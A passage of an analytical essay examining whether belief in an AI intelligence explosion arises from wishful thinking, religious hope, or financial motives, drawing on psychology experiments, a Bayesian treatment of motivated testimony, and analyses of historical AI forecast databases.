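Proudfoot takes her account of the motive from *terror management theory*. Its proponents think that the drive to survive, combined with the knowledge that we will die, produces a terror that people control by believing in some form of immortality. She suggests that the singularity offers a "new-and-improved therapy for death anxiety", and adds in a note that this does not make the hypothesis false. The technology writer Kevin Kelly proposed a pattern that would fit this account. According to his "Maes-Garreau law", forecasters place the technology that would save them just within their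 own lifetimes.

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence made a similar suggestion in *Future of AI 5* (2016). He suspected that some non-religious people are uncomfortable with the fact that life ends, and he called the resulting faith "Singularism", with the singularity as its Day of Judgment. He offered this as a plausible explanation for debates that had puzzled him and did not claim to have tested it.

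Francis Heylighen, who wrote the reply to Proudfoot's chapter, agreed about the parallels but thought they might not need a psychological explanation, since the futurists could have taken the ideas directly from religion. He described Tipler as a devout Catholic. He suggested that atheists may instead want to reinterpret the afterlife scientifically so that religion can no longer use it to win converts.

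Robert Geraci, a scholar of religious studies, has developed the historical version of this explanation. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and new bodies to live in it. He found all three in popular science books on robotics and AI. He interviewed researchers for a later book of the same name, and Geraci and Robinson have since compared the structure of Moravec's and Kurzweil's claims with texts such as Revelation and 4 Ezra. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci writes that belief in transcendently intelligent computers and in uploading minds results from the Judaeo-Christian ideas that pervade Western culture.

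Resemblance alone is weak support for that claim. A writer who reached a belief by calculation may still describe it in religious language, because that is the language people have for enormous changes. Beliefs that the technical argument does not need would be better evidence. Moravec and Tipler predict that future machines will bring back everyone who has ever lived. Good's argument does not require the dead to return, so a religious hope is a reasonable explanation for that prediction. MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimates of research labour contain no such additions, and it is harder to see what religion would explain about them. Geraci's claim could also be tested directly. If it is right, researchers from countries with no apocalyptic tradition should find the idea less convincing than Western researchers who know the same facts.

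Several other writers have made the comparison with religion without adding much to the evidence about causes. Cole-Turner (2012), a theologian, compared the intelligence explosion with popular Christian beliefs about the future. Singler studied communities that deride religion and aim to perfect human rationality, and found that they still return to religious stories. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, points to digital gods, moral codes and threats of damnation.

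### Money and status

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, gave an explanation based on self-interest in *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019). She was writing about forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon, not about the intelligence explosion itself. Such forecasts help AI laboratories and safety organisations raise money, and they make the staff seem important. They can also justify secrecy, which makes the claims harder to check, and people in these circles may feel pressure to agree.

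Her historical example was Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982. The Japanese government spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it, and the United States and Britain started their own programmes for fear of falling behind. The project relied heavily on one method, logic programming, and fell far short of its most ambitious goals.

Taylor was largely describing honest people with biased judgement, and Scott Alexander objected to her title because "scam" suggests deliberate fraud. The distinction matters because wishful thinking is about what people believe, not what they tell investors. Taylor's argument rests mostly on incentives and history. A stronger test would compare researchers who have the same technical knowledge but different amounts to gain, and she had no such comparison. Language models have improved enormously since 2019. The incentives she described were real,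 but they were little help in predicting how fast the technology would advance.

Other critics explain the belief by both money and religious hope. In *Apocalyptic AI*, a book based on his interviews, Geraci traces the influence of these ideas on government research funding. The Berliner Gazette's *artificial revelations between enchantment and enhancement* interprets him as saying that the apocalyptic story helps promote the industry and attract corporate and public money.

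The science journalist Adam Becker combines these explanations more fully in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes an "ideology of technological salvation" with three attractions for believers. It turns every problem into one for technology to solve, it promises endless growth and therefore profit, and it offers an escape from human limits, including death. The first attraction resembles the charge about favoured methods, since people who are good at building software have an obvious interest in a world where software solves everything. Becker also disputes the technical claims, such as the claim that exponential trends in computing can continue indefinitely.

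Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* discusses similar ideas in a more hostile tone. Its author and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the name "TESCREALism" for a group of futurist movements, and the essay compares their supporters to religious believers who look forward to Armageddon. Critics also apply the comparison to people who fear AI. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) begins with Moravec's and Kurzweil's promises to repair the world and free the mind from the body. It then discusses "doomers", who expect a superintelligent machine to outwit and destroy humanity, alongside a list of failed dates for the end of the world.

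| Critic | What explains the belief | Role of a favoured theory |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Habit of mind | People rely too much on theories in general |
| Bringsjord and Bringsjord | Faith, which they define partly by hope | None |
| Proudfoot | Hope of immortality, fear of death | A theory of personal identity |
| Geraci | Religious hope, with money as a result | None |
| Taylor | Money, status, social pressure | Only indirect, through the methods that attract funding |
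| Becker | Hope, fear of death, money, habit of mind | Confidence in technology as the answer to everything |
| Thelot | Hope and fear | None |

None of these critics makes the full charge, which is that researchers want the rewards of an intelligence explosion and therefore overrate the theory that might bring them those rewards. Hanson's point about theories and Taylor's point about rewards could each supply part of that argument, but a critic would still have to connect the two.

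### How much a motive proves

The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him while he was dozing and saw a snake seize its own tail. This vision was not evidence for the structure, but other chemists could test the idea, and it held up. In the 1940s, the writer C. S. Lewis complained about people who explain why an opponent is wrong before showing that he is wrong. He called the habit "Bulverism", after Ezekiel Bulver, its imaginary inventor.

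Yudkowsky made the same complaint in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan. When Horgan suggested that the singularity was an escapist fantasy, Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to predict facts by psychoanalysing people. The answer, he said, depends on whether each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to a larger or a smaller one, which no discovery about believers' wishes can settle.

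The psychologist Steven Pinker made a better version of Horgan's objection, which Muehlhauser quotes. Pinker said that being able to visualise a future, such as one with domed cities or jet-pack commuting, is no evidence that it is likely. Muehlhauser answered that the issue is probability, not literary genre. Both are right, since an idea's popularity in science fiction is not evidence for or against it.

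Motives matter when we have to take someone's word for something. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 claims of a certain kind are true. A fairly disinterested expert asserts such a claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. The expert will then assert 90 of the 100 true claims and 270 of the 900 false ones. Since 90 of these 360 assertions are true, hearing the expert assert a claim should raise our confidence in it from 10% to 25%.

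Now suppose the expert has a strong motive to make the claim, and would assert it with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. This expert asserts 95 true claims and 720 false ones, so only about 12% of the assertions (95 of 815) are true. If the expert would make the claim whether or not it was true, the probability that it is true stays at 10%.

A reader who first thought the expert disinterested, and then learned of the motive, should go from 25% down to about 12%. The drop only removes confidence that the testimony should never have produced, and leaves the reader slightly above the starting point, though it can feel like evidence against the claim. Testimony lowers the probability of a claim only if the speaker is more likely to make it when it is false. This could happen in principle, since a company close to an intelligence explosion might keep quiet about it while a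 struggling one boasted. If a company would boast with probability 0.4 when the claim is true and 0.8 when it is false, its boast should reduce our confidence from 10% to about 5%. No critic has shown that advocates in general behave like this.

Motives also limit what we can learn from agreement among experts. Three disinterested experts who reached their views independently would raise a probability of 10% to 75%, while three motivated ones would raise it only to about 16%. Experts who all learned the same argument from the same book or forum are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than either figure suggests.

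Philosophers who write about debunking arguments have reached similar conclusions without the arithmetic. Guy Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) separates the premise about what caused a belief from the premise that this cause does not track the truth. In Proudfoot's case, the first premise would be that fear of death makes people expect superintelligence, and the second that fear of death has nothing to do with how easily software can improve itself. The second is obviously true, but the first is hard to establish because someone who fears death may also have read Good, and either the fear or the reading might have been enough to produce the belief.

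John Pollock distinguished between two ways of attacking a belief. If a wall looks red and a trustworthy friend says it is white, you have evidence that it isn't red. If you learn instead that a red lamp is shining on the wall, you lose your reason for thinking it is red, but it may still be red. Discovering a motive for a belief is like discovering the lamp. A commenter on lukeprog's post applied a similar distinction to the intelligence explosion, separating criticisms that show it is unlikely from criticisms that only weaken the case for it and so move its probability back towards its starting point.

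In *The Future of an Illusion*, Freud called a belief an illusion if a wish played a prominent part in producing it. He said that illusions need not be false, though critics of religion often cite him to suggest otherwise. For example, a girl from an ordinary family may believe that a prince will come and marry her, and this has happened in a few cases.

Whether Good's conclusion follows from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't depend on what he wanted, and readers can check it for themselves. But a motive can still affect which arguments readers see. Muehlhauser printed each criticism together with his response. One commenter said this gave the impression that no criticism would appear until he had an answer ready, and another thought the list read like apologetics. Readers could check every argument on such a list and still miss a strong objection that its author had left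 out.

Many arguments about an intelligence explosion also depend on numbers that nobody can yet measure well, such as how quickly new ideas get harder to find. An advocate may choose a favourable number in good faith, but readers who cannot check it are relying on the advocate's judgement. They again have reason to give that judgement less weight if the advocate has a motive for believing in an explosion.

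### Advocates who dread an explosion, and sceptics with motives

Explanations based on hope have become harder to apply, because many people who expect an explosion now dread it. In the 1990s Yudkowsky looked forward to the singularity and wanted to bring it about sooner. He later decided that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He still expected an explosion after this change. If hope had been the main support for his belief, the belief should have weakened when he lost that hope.

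A claim can be stronger evidence when the person making it wishes it were false. Suppose an expert would assert such a claim with probability 0.7 if it were true and only 0.1 if it were false. The same calculation then raises the claim's probability from 10% to about 44%. But people who dread an explosion can still have an interest in predicting one, since their warnings bring them attention, donations and a sense of purpose.

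If wishful thinking affects people who fear an intelligence explosion, they must be wishing for importance or vindication. Being one of the few who understand the danger can be almost as flattering as having the winning theory of intelligence. It may also lead a researcher to overrate a favoured theory of how AI will go wrong. One way to tell the motives apart is to see how a person reacts to solid evidence that an explosion is unlikely. Someone who only fears an explosion should be relieved, while someone who wants to be proved right will tend to look for faults in the evidence.

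The religious comparison is not much help here. Apocalyptic stories contain both paradise and destruction, so critics can apply them to hopeful and terrified advocates alike. Because the comparison fits either attitude, an advocate's hope or terror is little evidence for it.

Sceptics have motives too. In the 2010 paper that gave the argument its three premises, Chalmers noted that academics had largely ignored the singularity and left the discussion to internet forums, popular books and independent institutes. He suspected that its speculative flavour had put them off. Academics may look foolish to colleagues if they take the idea seriously, and they risk very little by ignoring it. Some AI researchers have another reason to dismiss the idea. Proudfoot reports that they fear exaggerated claims will damage their field, and that one, Drew McDermott, wished Kurzweil "would stop writing these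 books!" People may also avoid thinking about an outcome they would find unbearable. Yudkowsky hoped to counter this habit with an exercise he called leaving a line of retreat.

Michael Anissimov, an advocate who also replied to the fideism chapter, accused its authors of something close to motivated reasoning. He thought their suggestion that minds may surpass ordinary computers came from a feeling that humans are special, and that people with this feeling look for arguments to defend it. He had no more evidence about the authors' feelings than they had about the hopes of singularity believers. His better point was that most cognitive scientists think of intelligence as something a computer could carry out. Readers can check that claim without knowing what anyone feels.

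Motive weakens a sceptic's testimony in the same way. If a disinterested expert would deny the claim with probability 0.9 when it is false and 0.3 when it is true, a denial should lower our confidence in it from 10% to about 4%. If the expert's reputation depends on seeming sober, and the probability of denying a true claim is therefore 0.7, the denial should lower our confidence only to about 8%.

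## Experiments on whether wanting leads to believing

A motive can change what experts assert without changing what they believe. To find out whether it also changes beliefs, psychologists and economists give people a reason to want one outcome and then ask what they expect. Since the experimenter creates the wish, the belief cannot have caused it. People in these experiments often guess that the outcome they want will happen, but it has been much harder to show that wanting an outcome raises the probability they assign to it. The clearest recent results come from people who hoped to avoid a loss, whereas critics mostly accuse AI researchers of being swayed by the hope of a gain.

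### Judging evidence and predicting events

The psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed the evidence for motivated reasoning in 1990. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, describe some of the experiments she collected. People rated a test as more or less valid depending on how well they had done on it. They found a research claim less convincing if it was bad news for them. After learning which traits supposedly lead to success, they changed their ratings of their own traits.

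Kunda thought that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a reasonable justification for it from the information they have. Krizan and Windschitl add a second limit, which applies when people know that somebody will check their answer. Someone who predicts the next card from a deck will soon find out if they were wrong, and will be more disappointed if they had counted on winning, whereas nobody can easily check how a person rates their own character. For this reason, Krizan and Windschitl doubt that motivated reasoning carries over to predictions, though they find the evidence for it in general compelling.

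Belief in an intelligence explosion is a prediction, but people arrive at it by judging arguments and evidence, and they may wait decades to learn whether they were right. In both respects it is more like the judgements in Kunda's review than like a bet on a card.

In 2011, Anthony Bastardi, Eric Uhlmann and Lee Ross published an experiment on how people evaluate scientific studies, which comes close to a researcher's situation. Their participants believed that home care was better for young children than day care, but some planned to use day care for their own. All of them read about two studies with different methods, one favouring each kind of care. Those who planned to use day care tended to find the study favouring it more convincing, and their opinion of day care improved. However, the experimenters did not assign these plans, so parents who intended to use day care may already have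 been less sure that home care was better, and readier to change their minds.

### Cards, darts and trivia

Outside the laboratory, wishes and expectations are usually correlated. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Herbert Hoover's predicted that their candidate would win. Krizan and Windschitl do not count this as evidence that wishes influence beliefs. What voters knew about a candidate could have affected both their preference and their prediction, or voters could have come to prefer the man they expected to win.

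Krizan and Windschitl therefore reviewed only experiments that varied how much participants wanted an outcome they could not affect. They found 17 reports. Many of the experiments used a method that Marks had tried on children in 1951. The children drew cards from packs after learning what share of each pack were picture cards. A picture card won a point with some packs and lost a point with others. When only a tenth of the cards were picture cards, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win a point, but none expected to if it would lose a point.

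Adults are less extreme. In 1953 another researcher repeated the experiment with undergraduates, who expected the marked card 61% of the time if it would win points and 48% of the time if it would lose them. The *odds ratio*, 61/39 divided by 48/52, is about 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean that the wish made no difference.

Krizan and Windschitl combined the results that were reported in enough detail. For probabilities and confidence ratings, they used *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the usual spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

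| What people were asked for | Samples | Participants | Effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prediction in a game of chance | 12 | 841 | Odds ratio 2.26, a moderate effect |
| A probability or confidence rating in a game of chance | 9 | 286 | *g* = 0.01, practically none |
| A probability in a more realistic setting, such as a darts contest | 5 | 409 | *g* = 0.20, small |

The first two rows probably differ because people use their wishes to break ties when they make predictions. Someone who knows that half the cards are marked can give that number as the probability, but to predict the next card they have to name one outcome. Since neither is more likely, they may as well name the one they want, and this does little harm to their judgement. Consistent with this, the effect on predictions was largest for evenly balanced packs, though the differences between packs were not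 statistically significant.

Results in realistic settings vary widely. In two experiments that divided people into teams for a darts contest, members of a team put its chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. Another experiment offered people $15 if a particular player won a dot-estimating contest. The offer raised their estimate of that player's chances only if they had already learned that the player won the first round. This fits Kunda's view that people need something to build a justification from. But when experimenters promised people lottery tickets if the stock market moved a certain way, their probability estimates did not change.

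In their own experiment, Krizan and Windschitl asked people to judge a teammate's chances in a trivia contest, and paid them more if the teammate won. People were too optimistic on easy subjects such as fast-food chains and too pessimistic on hard ones such as baroque music, but overall they did not favour their own side. They seem to have thought about how much their teammate would know and forgotten that the opponent would find the same questions easy or hard. A researcher could overrate a favoured theory in the same way, by thinking hard about its strengths and very little about a competitor's.

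In *How Prevalent Is Wishful Thinking?* (2010), Joachim Vosgerau offered another reason for doubt. He argued that high stakes excite people, who then mistake their excitement for a sign that the event is likely. This could make people overestimate the chance of outcomes they fear as well as those they want. If he is right, the high stakes of an intelligence explosion could lead both hopeful and frightened people to think it more likely.

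### Shocks and losses

Most of these experiments offered people something to win, but Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, gave them something to fear. In the first of their five experiments, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped patch flash on a screen for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. They knew in advance which tilt carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. Their answer had no effect on the shock, and they could earn money by being right, so they had good reason to report what they saw.

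People who dread a shock may persuade themselves that they saw the safe tilt, which would make them right more often when the patch is safe and less often when it is dangerous. Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking as this difference in accuracy. They kept switching which tilt was dangerous, so a habit of answering "left" could not produce the result.

The difference was about 4 percentage points in this experiment. The next three experiments were online, and the threat was losing money instead of a shock. The difference was about 17 points among 221 people who did the same task, 4 points among 426 who saw eight patches in a row and had to combine them, and 8 points among 407 who judged whether most of 100 dots were red or blue. Across the four experiments, people were right on average 78.1% of the time about safe patterns and 69.8% of the time about dangerous ones. Guessing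 would give 50%, so the threat removed almost a third of their advantage over guessing.

In the electric-shock experiment, people also stated their confidence, under a payment scheme that rewarded honesty. Their confidence shifted about as much as their answers did. This result goes beyond the card games, where a wish changed people's guesses but not their probability estimates.

Ambiguous evidence made the effect stronger in all four experiments. With electric shocks, for example, the difference was 2.4 points for the most obvious tilts and about 8 points for the least obvious.

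Paying people to be accurate usually did not reduce wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues varied the bonus for a correct answer by a factor of up to 200. In the first three experiments, a bigger bonus made people take longer and report more concentration, but they were no more accurate and no less wishful. In the dot task, however, people had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. Those who said they always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little wishful thinking, while those who never counted were right 73% of the time. Among people who sometimes counted, a larger bonus reduced wishful thinking, suggesting that money helps only when it leads people to get better evidence.

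The fifth experiment, with 600 people, compared losses with gains. Half started with £16 and lost 50p whenever one kind of pattern appeared. The others started with nothing and gained 50p whenever one kind appeared, so the possible earnings were the same. Those facing losses showed wishful thinking of about 14 points. Those hoping for gains showed a difference of about 5 points in the opposite direction, as if they were pessimistic. Some of them may have been hedging by answering that they had not seen the winning pattern, so that they could still earn the accuracy bonus if the gain did not come.

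Earlier results for gains were also unreliable. According to Engelmann and colleagues, an unpublished study by Mayraz found wishful thinking about prizes, but Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez found apparent pessimism when they tried to replicate it in 2022. Another economist, Coutts, found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks. The results for losses are more consistent, though they all come from one research team. Engelmann and colleagues replicated the electric-shock result with 50 new people.

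### A model of pleasant belief

Economists have built models of how far a wish should move a belief. Augias and Barreto (2022), in *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, assume that people enjoy expecting good outcomes but find it costly to depart from what the evidence supports. Suppose that the evidence gives an event a probability of *q*, and that the event would be worth Δ more to someone than its absence. If they believe in it with probability *p*, the expectation gives them *p*Δ of pleasure. The cost of the distortion is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, divided by a number *k*. The person settles on the *p* that maximises

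*p*Δ − (1/*k*) [*p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))].

At the maximum, a slightly higher *p* would add as much cost as pleasure. Setting the derivative to zero gives

*p*/(1 − *p*) = e^(*k*Δ) × *q*/(1 − *q*).

The wish therefore multiplies the odds by e^(*k*Δ). With more than two possible outcomes, the probability a person assigns to each is proportional to its honest probability times e^(*k* × utility).

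An honest probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. If *k*Δ is 1, the odds become 2.72 to 9, or about 23%. If *k*Δ is 2, they become 7.39 to 9, or about 45%. Someone who dreads the event as much as a person with a *k*Δ of 1 wants it has a *k*Δ of −1, and lowers the probability to about 4%.

The number *k*, which Augias and Barreto call "wishfulness", measures how easily a person's wishes move their beliefs. Burgh and Melo derive the same formula in *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2024), where *k* is one divided by a measure of how difficult it is to distort a belief. Nobody has measured *k* for AI researchers, so the figures of 23% and 45% only illustrate the formula.

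The model can also represent the critics' full accusation, in which a researcher wins the prize only if an intelligence explosion happens *and* their favoured theory is right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the unbiased probabilities are 10% for an explosion and 20% for the theory, that the two are independent, and that *k* times the value of the prize is 2.

| Outcome | Honest probability | Held probability |
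|---|---|---|
| Explosion, theory right (the prize) | 2% | 13.1% |
| Explosion, theory wrong | 8% | 7.1% |
| No explosion, theory right | 18% | 16.0% |
| No explosion, theory wrong | 72% | 63.8% |

The researcher now gives an explosion a 20% chance and the theory a 29% chance, so one wish has raised both beliefs. The wish has also made the two beliefs depend on each other. The researcher now puts the chance of an explosion at 45% if the theory is right, but still at 10% if it is wrong. Asking researchers the same question about their own method and then about a competitor's could reveal such a gap.

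The formula implies that larger prizes produce larger distortions, but when Engelmann and colleagues raised the possible loss fiftyfold, from £0.10 to £5, wishful thinking rose by only 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Part of the reason may be that feelings do not grow in proportion to money. Average reported anxiety rose only from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale. These results weaken an argument critics might make, that AI researchers must be extremely biased because no prize is larger than the one they imagine.

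Engelmann and colleagues suggest instead that self-deception carries no penalty up to a certain limit and is impossible beyond it. Burgh and Melo (2025) study almost exactly this kind of penalty in *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking*. If people can at most double a probability, someone whose unbiased estimate is 10% will believe 20%, whether the prize is a few pounds or a place in history. In this model, the size of the bias depends on how far the evidence lets people distort their beliefs, and a larger prize adds very little.

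### From volunteers to AI researchers

The evidence about an intelligence explosion leaves plenty of room for interpretation, because so much depends on numbers that nobody can yet measure well. A forecaster who expects to wait twenty years for an answer also has little reason to fear embarrassment or disappointment soon. Both conditions should make wishful thinking stronger than it is among volunteers who predict a card and see it seconds later.

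A long wait may also raise confidence without any wish. Hanson explained belief in distant events using a 2008 review in *Science* by Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope. The review reported that students predicting the results of experiments were more confident that the results would confirm the theory when the experiment was further in the future. Their careers did not depend on the theory, so distance alone seems to have made them trust it more. A researcher predicting the success of a favoured theory in 2045 could be influenced by both distance and a wish, and the forecast would not show which was responsible. But a student's prediction about one experiment is very different from a specialist's forecast about a whole technology.

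The difference between gains and losses creates a more serious problem for the charge. Experimenters have had the most trouble finding wishful thinking about gains, which are what people who hope for an explosion have in mind. People who dread an explosion are facing a loss, and if the results of Engelmann and colleagues carried over directly, they would think it less likely than the evidence suggests. That would count against wishful thinking as an explanation of why frightened people expect an explosion, and it would mean that sceptics who find the idea unbearable are biased too.

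A critic can reply that evidence against a theory threatens the reputation of a researcher who has defended it for twenty years, and so might be as unwelcome as the dangerous tilt. This is plausible, but no experiment described here tested it. It also changes the charge, since the researcher would be protecting a position they already hold. We would then expect the strongest bias in people with long public records, and much less in newcomers who hope to become famous.

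Expertise may not do much to reduce wishful thinking. Massey et al. (2011) expected experience to teach people which outcomes are more likely, but also to give them reasons to expect the outcome they prefer. They followed sports fans through a season and found that, despite regular feedback and rewards for accuracy, the fans were as optimistic about their preferred teams after four months as after four weeks. AI researchers also get quick feedback on whether a new method works on a test, but nobody has seen a series of intelligence explosions from which to learn how often they happen.

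A public reputation gives experts a far stronger reason to be accurate than the £10 bonuses in the laboratory. The dot task suggests that this will help with some questions and not others. Researchers can test whether their method beats a competitor's by running both, which is rather like counting the dots, but they cannot test the effects of a machine that does not exist yet. On that question, caring more about the right answer may only make them think longer about the same ambiguous evidence.

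Researchers also differ from the volunteers in that they can affect the outcome. Krizan and Windschitl left such cases out of their review, since a runner who badly wants to win will train harder and so is more likely to win. Likewise, people who want an explosion may work to bring one about. If they raise billions of dollars for computers because of that wish, they are right to think an explosion somewhat more likely. Experiments with cards cannot measure how much of a founder's confidence is justified in this way.

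An average also can't show whether a particular researcher is prone to wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues gave each person many trials and compared one half of the person's answers with the other half. The correlation was about 0.5, which means that some people are consistently more wishful than others. Most showed some wishful thinking, but some consistently showed the opposite bias. A critic who accuses a named researcher of wishful thinking therefore needs evidence about that person, such as a record of forecasts that went wrong in the direction the person wanted.

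## What the records of AI forecasts show

People who hope that advanced technology will save them from death have a motive to expect it within their lifetimes. This version of the wishful-thinking charge is easy to check, because published forecasts have dates and the forecasters' ages are known. Researchers who checked found little sign of the pattern. They did find that forecasts differ widely between groups, but selection could explain this as well as hope could. Some recent forecasts were much too early, and others were much too late.

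### Hope and the forecaster's lifespan

Kevin Kelly's *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007) describes how Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to live forever by copying their minds into computers. In 1993 she gave a talk about people who had publicly predicted such copying, and compared the dates they gave with the years they would turn seventy. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the two matched in every case. Maes did not keep the data, so nobody can check this.

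Kelly and a researcher then collected all the predictions of the singularity they could find, along with the predictors' dates of birth. Half of the predictions put the singularity within the predictor's lifetime, assuming that the predictor lived to 100. Kelly nevertheless proposed that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them, and called this the Maes-Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. His own data hardly support the law, since only half of the predictions fit it, even with an assumed lifespan that few people reach.

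He also suggested that people tend to place future technologies within their own lifetimes because they find it hard to imagine the world after their death. Even a strong link between forecasts and lifespans would therefore not prove wishful thinking.

If hope shapes AI forecasts, they should vary with the forecaster's age. Suppose people expect to live to 80 and predict that human-level AI will arrive just before they die. A 30-year-old would then expect to wait almost 50 years and a 60-year-old almost 20, so each extra year of age would shorten the predicted wait by a year. If people went by the evidence alone, forecasters with the same information in the same year would give the same date, whatever their ages.

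### Armstrong and Sotala's test

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the law on a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. Two researchers had compiled it for the Singularity Institute, an organisation that critics accuse of wishful thinking. Of the predictions, 95 included some kind of date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the stated year if the forecaster gave one with a 50% chance.

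Armstrong and Kaj Sotala could estimate the forecaster's year of death for 55 of the predictions, and they compared each forecast with that year. In his early calculations, Sotala assumed that everyone would live to 80, or to their current age if they were already older. Only 12 of the 55 forecasts, or 22%, fell within five years of the expected death. If the forecasts had been spread evenly over the 60 years around the expected death, about nine would have fallen in that range.

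Kelly's law, as he worded it, requires only that the technology arrive before the forecaster dies. In Sotala's early calculations, 31 of 65 predictions put AI within the forecaster's expected lifetime and 34 put it later. When he kept only the earliest prediction from each person, the figures were 19 and 27. In both counts, more than half of the predictions put AI too late to save the forecaster from death.

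The predictions did show a different pattern, with about a third putting AI between 16 and 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala mention the common explanation that a forecast of about 20 years makes a researcher's present work look important and can't be proved wrong during that researcher's career. This motive would concern reputation, and it might affect only what people say in public. People may also say "about twenty years" when they think something is possible but have no idea how to do it.

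Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, and Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) repeated the claim in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the claim rested on a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how each person had reached the prediction, not whether that person was an expert. One of its eight possible entries was "expert authority", which roughly meant that the prediction relied on expert judgement without further reasons. Good, Kurzweil and Moravec were each counted as both expert and non-expert, because they gave reasons on some occasions and not on others. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, which does not affect their result about lifespans because that result didn't depend on the column.

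### What a correlation near zero rules out

The research group AI Impacts edited the same database, removing duplicates, survey results, predictions that were not about general AI, and repeated predictions by the same person less than ten years apart. It also added some missing predictions, bringing the total to 65. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI was −0.017. A correlation of −1 would mean that the wait falls in exact proportion to age, and 0 means no such relationship. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* treats this result as evidence that wishful thinking does not strongly influence AI predictions.

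How much the number rules out depends on how widely forecasters disagree for other reasons. Suppose that their ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, that each extra year of age shortens the predicted wait by *b* years, and that everything else adds disagreement with a standard deviation of 20 years. The correlation is then

*r* = −15*b* / √((15*b*)² + 20²).

If people follow the law fully, *b* is 1 and the correlation is −0.6, which would have been easy to detect in the data. If hope shortens the predicted wait by only a quarter of a year for each year of age, the correlation is about −0.18. With 65 forecasts, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.25 in either direction, so this weaker effect could go unnoticed.

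Extreme forecasts weaken the test further. A few forecasts in the database were so distant that the average date was 2067, while the median was 2037. If disagreement from other causes had a standard deviation of 100 years instead of 20, even the full law would produce a correlation of only −0.15. Armstrong and Sotala's count is better evidence because a forecast for the year 3000 counts as one miss, just like a forecast for 2090.

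AI Impacts also allows that some other effect may be hiding the law. For example, older researchers have seen more predictions fail, which may make them more cautious and cancel out any increase in optimism with age. Good's forecasts moved this way, as Muehlhauser found in a 2016 review of early predictions. In 1962 Good guessed that the decisive machine would come in 1978, and in 1970 he guessed about 1994, so the wait he predicted grew from 16 years to 24.

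A wish that is equally strong at every age would not affect the correlation between age and forecast. If a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old both badly want to see their methods succeed, and each takes ten years off an honest estimate, both forecasts are ten years too early and age still makes no difference. The wish for scientific glory may be like this. Older researchers have less time left to achieve it, but younger ones are often impatient too.

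The database may also cover the wrong event. Human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from death, but copying a mind into a computer might. AI Impacts therefore thinks the law could still hold for predictions of mind copying or the singularity, the subjects Maes and Kelly looked at. It also suggests testing whether people who think AI will be good for society expect it sooner. This would be a more direct test of wishful thinking than comparing predictions by age, although expecting AI soon could also make people more hopeful about it.

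### Who makes forecasts and who publishes them

Forecasts differ much more by occupation than by age. AI Impacts sorted the forecasters into researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with the full range of human abilities), other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. The medians below come from its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* and cover forecasts made since 2000. The percentages come from Armstrong's reanalysis, which Grace published with her correction.

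| Group | Forecasts since 2000 | Median date for human-level AI | Forecasts 10–25 years ahead | Forecasts over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers, who have the most to gain from AGI, expected it 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did, as critics who suspect wishful thinking would predict. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* points instead to selection bias, since people who already think AGI is feasible soon are more likely to go into AGI research. AI Impacts thinks this bias is probably no larger than the gap, about two decades, but it cannot exclude wishful thinking.

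AGI researchers may also have had expertise that others lacked, and this looks more likely now than it did when AI Impacts wrote. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says that the people who can see the next generation of AI systems most clearly have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though still too optimistic.

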